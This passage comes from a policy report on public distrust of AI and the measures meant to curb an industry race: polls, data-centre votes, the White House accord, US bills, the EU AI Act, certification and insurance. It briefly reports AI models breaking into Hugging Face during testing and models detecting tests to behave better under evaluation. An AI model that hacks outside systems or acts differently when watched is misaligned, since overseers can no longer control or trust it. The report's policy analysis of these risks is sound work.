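| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

Non-users make up 51 percent of adults, so about 23 percent of all adults avoid chatbots and give inaccuracy as a major reason. The share kept away by distrust alone must be smaller, because people could give several reasons and the most common was lack of interest, which greater accuracy wouldn't change.

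Even people who avoid AI only because it is inaccurate may be reacting to their own experience of a chatbot making things up, rather than to another company's carelessness. The survey can't distinguish that experience from a bad reputation, and only the effect of reputation would be a spillover. Distrust has probably kept some people from using AI, but nobody has a good estimate of how many would have used it if companies had been more careful.

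### Differences between countries and sectors

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned than excited about AI. In the median country, 34 percent were, compared with 50 percent in the United States that year. Concern outweighed excitement in every country except Israel and South Korea, according to the Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI*.

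Comparing countries doesn't show how trust affects AI adoption, because countries differ in many other ways. For example, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) shows that people in emerging economies report more AI training and knowledge than people in advanced ones. Training could make people both more willing to trust AI and better able to use it, even if trust itself had no effect on use.

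Distrust seems most likely to slow AI adoption in medicine. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 60 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with AI handling tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30 percent were comfortable. Americans were more open to administrative uses and generally wanted a person to review the AI's work. In the experiments by Longoni and colleagues, that kind of oversight stopped people from holding one algorithm's failure against another.

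But 20 percent of adults already ask chatbots for medical advice. People may accept risks from a free chatbot they choose to use at home that they wouldn't accept from a hospital. A hospital also has a reputation to protect and could put off buying an AI system because it expects patients to object. If so, the chains in the pharmacy example would be more likely than their customers to stop using chatbots after the scandal.

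### Why voters turned against data centres

Companies need permission to build the data centres that run AI, and a town can refuse it even if half its residents use ChatGPT. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them and won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

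Opponents of data centres objected mainly to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). None of these depends on how carefully a company tests its models.

A Politico poll suggests how much the bills matter. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports how many people would support a new data centre in their area.

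| What the question said about energy bills | Would support a local data centre |
|---|---|
| No increase mentioned | 37% |
| $5 more a month | 23% |
| $50 more a month | 12% |

When the question mentioned no increase in cost, only 28 percent opposed the data centre, fewer than supported it. An extra $5 a month lost more than a third of the supporters. Data centres still lost 40 of 41 local votes, but the places that voted were probably unusual, because residents seldom organise a ballot measure unless a project already worries them. The ballot results show that local opposition can win, but they don't measure national opinion on AI.

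Campaigners' reasons may also differ from voters'. Someone angry about AI for another reason, such as losing work to it, might use the only AI question on the ballot to express that anger. This would fit Amodei's view that hostility to data centres reflects wider economic anxiety. A belief that AI companies are reckless could also have motivated votes, but there is little evidence for this without a survey of why people voted as they did.

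Pandey treats the votes and the summer's security incidents as parts of a single "trust collapse", along with falling technology shares and the resignation of Nvidia's founder after revelations about affairs. These troubles came at about the same time, but careless deployment caused few of them. The votes fit step 3 in that a careful company loses its building site along with a careless one, but they don't show that an unsafe product was to blame.

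National politics offers somewhat better evidence that safety matters. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in September 2026 about 80 percent of adults told pollsters that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. But about as many gave the same priority to protecting workers. A truck driver in Minnesota said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and that threat would be greater if the trucks worked well.

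### An experiment on AI in government

People can withdraw permission even when nothing has gone wrong. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this in a preregistered survey experiment with 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read three short descriptions of government work, covering taxes, welfare benefits and bail decisions.

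Some descriptions had human officials doing the work. Others had AI doing routine tasks and explained the benefits, such as greater efficiency. A third kind gave these benefits but also warned that the government would come to depend on the AI, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that its reasoning would be hard to understand. After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control on scales from 1 to 7, and chose whether the state should use more AI, less AI or the current amount.

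Reading only about the benefits of AI raised participants' average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but also raised their sense of losing control from 4.14 to 4.50. Reading any of the three warnings raised that sense to about 5.4 and lowered trust below its level for human officials. Between 66 and 71 percent of participants who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

The AI made no mistakes in any of these descriptions. The participants objected to how much power the government was handing over, and more careful testing would not have resolved that objection. Wuttke and colleagues call the pattern "failure by success", because an AI that works well tends to spread until people notice how much depends on it. If they are right, an industry that never released a product carelessly could still lose public acceptance.

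The experiment probably overstates the effect. Participants read an explicit warning, waited at least 30 seconds before they could continue, and then answered immediately. The experiment included no equivalent warning about human officials, who can also be slow, biased and hard to challenge. Some of the lost trust may therefore be a reaction to reading any criticism of government.

### Whether the public tells AI companies apart

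A poll can help test step 2 if it asks about each company by name. If OpenAI has an accident and its rating falls but Google's doesn't, people are telling the companies apart. The surveys of oil brands after the Deepwater Horizon spill allowed that comparison, but many AI polls ask only about "AI companies".

Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) is typical. In July 2026 the progressive pollster found that 23 percent of people in closely contested congressional districts viewed AI companies favourably and 65 percent unfavourably. Only 12 percent had no opinion, so most were willing to judge the industry as a group. They may still see differences between companies, just as people who dislike politicians in general can have a favourite.

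Navigator Research polled people on some technology executives separately. Elon Musk's unfavourable ratings exceeded his favourable ones by 25 points, Mark Zuckerberg's by 21 and Jeff Bezos's by 20. These scores come from surveys in different months, and people may have been judging the men's wealth or politics instead of their AI. The pollster's list doesn't include the heads of OpenAI or Anthropic.

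Pew found that in February 2026, 44 percent of adults used ChatGPT, 24 percent Google's Gemini, 17 percent Microsoft's Copilot and 6 percent Anthropic's Claude. The shares for all seven chatbots in the survey add up to 116 percent, while 49 percent of adults use at least one, so the average user has tried more than two. These people have the experience to compare products, and could blame one company and switch to another. The half of adults who use no chatbot also vote, but they know AI companies mostly from the news.

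### Why a falling trend cannot identify the cause

Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, interprets the rise in Pew's figures from 37 to 52 percent as evidence that people trust AI less the more they see of it. But the overall figure barely changed between 2023 and 2026, when people saw far more of AI. Careless deployment could explain the jump in 2023, since ChatGPT came out with known flaws, but so could the discovery that a computer could suddenly write essays and do office work.

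Job fears fit the later changes better. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent, and the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39 to 55 percent. This is only a correlation, but a link is plausible among people starting their careers.

Similar shares of adults said AI was moving too fast before and after the security incidents of summer 2026. In February, 63 percent told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of 2,140 adults said much the same in a late-September poll by the Associated Press and NORC. These results don't prove that opinion stayed the same, because Pew let people answer "not sure" and 16 percent did.

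Pew's next survey, of 5,273 adults in October, found that more people thought AI was moving too fast (Park, 2026, *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*). The break-ins may have contributed, but the head of Anthropic had also called for a slowdown that September, and data centres had become an issue in the midterm campaign. Park also reports sharp increases in the share of people who expect AI to harm the environment and schools, concerns that have little to do with hacking during a test. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that views were already getting worse in March, four months before OpenAI disclosed the first break-in.

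A pollster could isolate an incident's effect on trust if the news broke in the middle of a survey. Suppose 1,000 people answer on Monday and Tuesday, a chatbot scandal breaks on Tuesday night, and another 1,000 answer on Wednesday and Thursday. Job fears and electricity prices hardly change in two days, so a sudden difference in trust between similar groups would probably be due to the scandal. Asking the same people about several companies would also show whether trust in other companies fell, and asking again months later would show whether the effect lasted. The closest evidence comes from AAA's surveys before and after the Uber and Cruise crashes, but those were months apart.

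Some public worries concern unsafe products. When Navigator Research tested messages about AI in July 2026, the ones that worried people most were about harm to children, harm to health, and rising prices. More testing might prevent some of these harms, such as a chatbot giving a child dangerous advice. Careless deployment may therefore be one of several causes of distrust, but these surveys can't show how much distrust would disappear if every company became more careful.

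## Rules and agreements meant to stop a race in AI

The industries that kept their standards up usually had a rule that covered every competitor, outsiders who checked whether firms followed it, and a penalty for those that didn't. Where buyers could also compare firms, as with crash ratings, firms competed to be safer. It therefore matters whether a measure for AI binds every competitor, lets outsiders check compliance, penalizes violations, and lets the public tell careful firms from careless ones.

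Different measures could interrupt different steps of the argument. Penalties make carelessness less profitable (step 1). Information about individual firms makes people less likely to blame all AI for one firm's failure (step 2), and a common rule gives competitors less reason to copy a careless firm (step 4).

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, each company agreed to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give its safety staff enough power to keep models from hacking other systems. Each also agreed to bring in outside assessors and have an independent committee of its board review progress.

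The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on the ones listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
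| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor has examined a single model. The companies also choose and pay their auditors, as borrowers do with credit rating agencies.

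Nobody enforces the accord. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) points out that the accord contains no penalties. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models, have not signed it, and neither has any Chinese developer.

An internal safety team can notice a danger but lack the power to stop the work. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' security concerns months before its models broke into Hugging Face. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had called for faster testing. A board committee that hears directly from an outside auditor might have more influence, because executives answer to the board.

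The accord is most likely to help at step 4. A company that sees its rivals hire serious auditors has more reason to expect them to be careful, so it risks less by being careful itself. But the accord doesn't limit how fast anyone may go, so the race stays just as fast in Gan's model. Its signatories present it as a beginning. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, and that Washington is considering giving the agreement legal force.

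### Government approval without a law

The US government already influences when companies release models, although no statute requires its approval. An executive order set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. In summer 2026, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, according to an article by the Center for American Progress. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

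In this case the review delayed a release, which the accord is not meant to do. But companies can't plan for a review whose standards they don't know. In August five Democratic senators complained that the oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque, according to a statement from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). In their letter, published by the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand as *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they ask for a law that would tell companies and their customers what the rules are. Secrecy also keeps customers from learning much about which models are safer, so a careful company gets no credit for passing easily.

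### Three bills before Congress

In a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), several campaign groups wrote that leading AI companies had "broken the public trust time and again". They asked for binding safety standards set by the government and for compulsory independent audits. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies, but thought only a law could make every company accept them.

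By early December Congress had three serious proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stricter state laws. None has passed, and Trump still opposed federal legislation when he announced the accord.

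The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least demanding because it sets no binding federal safety standards. It relies on private organisations to check companies. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the version introduced in July, which Trahan has since revised. Under that version, a new official would license these organisations and receive reports of critical incidents. These include losing control of a model, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

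According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, companies would have had 72 hours to report an incident. Congress's audit office would also have examined every year whether the checkers were still independent of the companies they checked. That provision addresses the conflict of interest that affects credit ratings, though an annual report could expose the problem but not fix it.

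Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would also do the testing under this bill. It would directly weaken step 1, because a company could no longer win customers from more careful rivals by launching before it had finished the required tests. However, a release licence would do less about risks during research, which is when last summer's break-ins happened.

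The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the strongest of these measures. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The evaluators would be backed by a regulator, as INPO's inspectors are and METR's staff at Anthropic were not.

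It is also the only one of the three that deals with speed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or how much computing power and other resources go into them. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. In the race models, a shared limit on speed removes the pressure to match a rival.

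The draft would let the Commerce Secretary order emergency halts almost immediately, but its main weakness is that most of its other measures would start only after 18 months, which is as long as the takeoff period in Gan's main racing scenario. Hashim and colleagues call the draft the only bipartisan bill of the three. It has one Republican backer so far.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is already law and covers companies that offer their models in the EU, wherever they are based. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general models have had to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

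The European Commission enforces these duties, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model. These penalties bear on step 1, and also on step 4 because they apply to every large developer in the European market.

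Independent checking is weaker. The Commission can examine a model or appoint experts to do so, but developers are mainly responsible for testing their own models. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) notes that enforcement and incident records for AI still lag behind those for aviation and medicines. The Act also applies less clearly to research models than to models on sale.

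The Act sets separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applications. Most were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to late 2027 or 2028, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Delays like this can put careful firms at a disadvantage, because a company that prepared for the original date has already paid for work that its competitors can put off.

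### Certificates for careful companies

These laws would do little to help a customer choose between two approved products. Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose independent certificates for that purpose. They see AI as a market for lemons, because buyers can't verify a firm's safety claims. Publishing more information doesn't solve this, because an honest company would reveal its weaknesses to regulators, competitors and people who might sue it, while a secretive one would avoid that risk.

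Their certificate would depend on what a product does in real use. A hospital's chatbot, for example, might have to show that patients got correct advice and that staff caught its mistakes. The developer's ethics board and written procedures would not be enough. This is sensible given the experience of Responsible Care, whose auditors checked management systems while emissions stayed much the same.

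But outcomes are hard to measure. Harm may take months to appear, and a product can change with each update. Models can increasingly detect tests and may behave better during them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues therefore want monitoring to continue after release. This would catch more problems, but it would cost more and require access to hospitals' or customers' data.

A trusted certificate would mostly interrupt step 2. After a competitor's failure, buyers could see that a certified firm had met a standard the competitor had not. But certification is voluntary, so the least careful companies can ignore it. A certificate also works only if buyers trust the issuer. After the melamine scandal, foreign buyers treated inspected Chinese dairy firms no better than uninspected ones.

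The issuer's independence depends partly on who pays it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* reports that in many cases AI companies have paid the organisations that review them and have hired away their staff with better pay. The article, by the former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, suggests that companies fund a separate nonprofit, which would then finance and certify evaluators. It also calls on Congress to authorise a self-regulatory body that could set and enforce standards. Such a body would resemble INPO more than the accord does, because companies could not ignore it.

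### Insurance for disasters

Insurance could make carelessness expensive before anything goes wrong. It matters most when a disaster would cost more than the responsible company owns.

Suppose a company with $5 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $50 billion disaster. The expected damage is $50 million a year, but the company can't lose more than its assets, so its own expected loss is only $5 million a year. A safety measure that cost $10 million a year and halved the risk would reduce the expected damage by $25 million a year. It would reduce the company's expected loss by only $2.5 million, so a company that cared only about profit would not pay for it.

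An insurer that had to cover the full $50 billion could lower the premium by $25 million if the company adopted the measure. The company would then come out $15 million ahead. But if the insurer charged the same premium regardless, the company would lose even its original $2.5 million incentive to adopt the measure, because the insurer would pay for the disaster. Insurance improves safety only if the insurer's checks and discounts outweigh this effect, which economists call moral hazard.

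Trout concludes that insurance can improve safety most when a catastrophe would hurt people other than the company's customers. Customers already punish companies for ordinary product failures, so an insurer has less to add there. He recommends requiring a few major developers to carry catastrophe insurance, ideally through a single mutual insurer like the nuclear industry's. He would forbid them to use their own insurance subsidiaries, because that would leave the risk with the company.

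Trout prefers a single insurer partly because competing insurers can race to the bottom too. To win customers, some have set premiums too low, and others have encouraged firms to tick boxes or hide information. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a stake in the subject, though he says the company did not fund the research.

To set the $25 million discount in the example, the insurer would also have to know how much the safety measure helps. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate that. An insurer would have to rely on near misses, tests and expert judgment, and a bad estimate could lead it to reward the wrong precautions.

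Insurance against lawsuits also depends on clear liability, which AI companies don't yet face. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. If the SAFE AI Act's liability rules became law, companies and insurers could better estimate what a model's actions might cost them.

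### How the measures compare

The entries for the three bills and for insurance describe proposals.

| Measure | Binds every competitor? | Who checks? | Penalty | Can the public tell firms apart? | Step it could interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No, only six companies | Auditors that companies hire | None | Only if companies publish the results | 4, weakly |
| FRONTIER Act | Large developers in the US | Private organisations | Government can block dangerous models | Partly, from companies' reports | 1, in the worst cases |
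| MONITOR Act | Frontier developers in the US | Private organisations | No release without approval | Only which models passed | 1 and 4 |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers in the US | Government evaluators | Blocked releases and liability | Only which models passed | 1 and 4 |
| EU AI Act, general models | Those offering models in the EU | Mainly the developer, with Commission powers to investigate | Fines or withdrawal | Hardly | 1 and 4 |
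| Certification | No | An independent certifier | Loss of the certificate | Yes, if buyers trust the certifier | 2 |
| Compulsory insurance | Only the largest developers | The insurer | Higher premiums or no cover | Not unless premiums are public | 1 |

The public would learn little from the binding measures about which companies are more careful. Certificates would provide that information but would not restrain a company that refuses to take part. Combining measures would therefore address more of the problem than any one alone. For instance, a law could set a minimum standard, and certificates could reward companies that exceed it.

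### Whether regulation makes people trust or use AI

Rules might also weaken step 3 if people are more willing to use AI when they know someone checks it. There is little direct evidence that they are, although many supporters of regulation assume it.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite surveys by the consultancy Bain and the technology company IBM, in which firms that invested in responsible AI could adopt AI faster. Good oversight may have given these firms confidence, or well-run firms with money to spare might be better at both oversight and adoption. The surveys cover voluntary investments, so they don't show the effect of a law.

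A 2026 survey of 56 venture capital practitioners, also cited in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, found that 73 percent expected companies with better responsible AI practices to be more successful financially, but only 14 percent rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. These answers support the case for certificates better than the claim that regulation raises trust, since nobody measured whether the respondents invested more in certified or regulated firms.

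In the Council on Foreign Relations' discussions with leaders from government, Wall Street, technology companies and universities, participants wanted evidence that AI was reliable, secure and safe before they could reassure their boards and clients. Their concerns matter because they approve large purchases. But they were telling a policy institute what they wanted, and they might have bought the same products without that evidence, just as many people use chatbots they don't trust.

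The closest experimental support for the claim that regulation increases adoption comes from Longoni and colleagues, who found that human oversight keeps blame from spreading between algorithms. A regulator's approval might reassure people in a similar way, or they might trust the regulator as little as many Europeans trusted theirs after mad cow disease. The claim is plausible but will remain untested until someone compares similar buyers with and without a rule.

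### Why cooperating companies risk breaking the law

American competition law forbids agreements that restrain trade, an obstacle for AI companies that want to slow down together but not for one that slows down alone. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to stop training new models for three months, customers would have fewer new products to choose from, just as drivers would have less petrol if two oil companies agreed to produce less.

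In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) explains how antitrust law applies to safety agreements between AI companies. Courts treat the most harmful agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Courts would probably apply this more lenient test to agreements to share test methods or accident reports. A joint pause is riskier because a court could see it as a restriction on output, even if its purpose was to prevent a disaster.

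Fear of a lawsuit under competition law can discourage even lawful cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. Felstead thinks they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention. They may also have wanted to protect their secrets, so the example doesn't prove competition law was the reason.

Felstead suggests several remedies. An existing law treats joint research more leniently and limits damages, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress could extend it to pauses that respond to a specific danger, provided they are public, temporary and open to review. Congress could also exempt the exchange of information about AI risks, as it did for cyber threats in 2015. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation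 between competitors in December 2024, could issue new guidance without waiting for Congress.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, opposed that withdrawal. He also helps lead the White House's AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), so the companies already meet one of the officials who could give them clearer guidance. But his support wouldn't fully protect them, because private parties can also sue under competition law.

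Companies could abuse an exemption by calling a pause a safety measure when they wanted to give the slowest of them time to catch up. Requiring a public reason and an end date would make that harder. A legal limit on every company would avoid most of the problem, since companies that obey a law don't need an agreement with each other.

### Small companies, delays and foreign rivals

Rules can also protect large companies from smaller ones. A $10 million audit would take 0.05 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion a year, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. Chen (2026) argues in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that the largest labs can afford compliance costs that smaller competitors can't.

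The usual reply is to exempt small companies or require less of them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act varied its requirements with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This protects start-ups, but it may exempt the companies most tempted to cut corners. New York's new garages were more lenient than established ones when they had competitors nearby. A limit based on what a model can do would be safer than one based on revenue alone, because a small company can also build a dangerous model.

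Approval rules also delay useful products. If a medical model would prevent 100 deaths a month and its approval takes six months longer than necessary, 600 people die who could have been saved. The EU's long freeze on genetically modified crops shows that approvals can stall even when scientists generally consider the products safe. Clear standards, deadlines for regulators and faster approval for low-risk uses would shorten these delays. But testing is meant to hold products back until they have been checked, so no rule can make companies more careful without causing some delay.

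Foreign competitors are harder to deal with. The White House has argued that slowing down would give China an advantage. Even if every American company slowed down, businesses could still download Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can run on their own computers. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that institutions are exploring these models for important decisions.

A country can still regulate products sold within its borders. It could require a bank that uses a foreign model to meet the same safety standard as one that uses an American model. Large buyers in finance and healthcare could also demand that standard in their contracts without waiting for a law. These requirements would protect careful suppliers from losing those customers to less careful foreign ones. They would do little about a hacker who downloads the same foreign model, or about a race between governments that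 want powerful AI for their armed forces.
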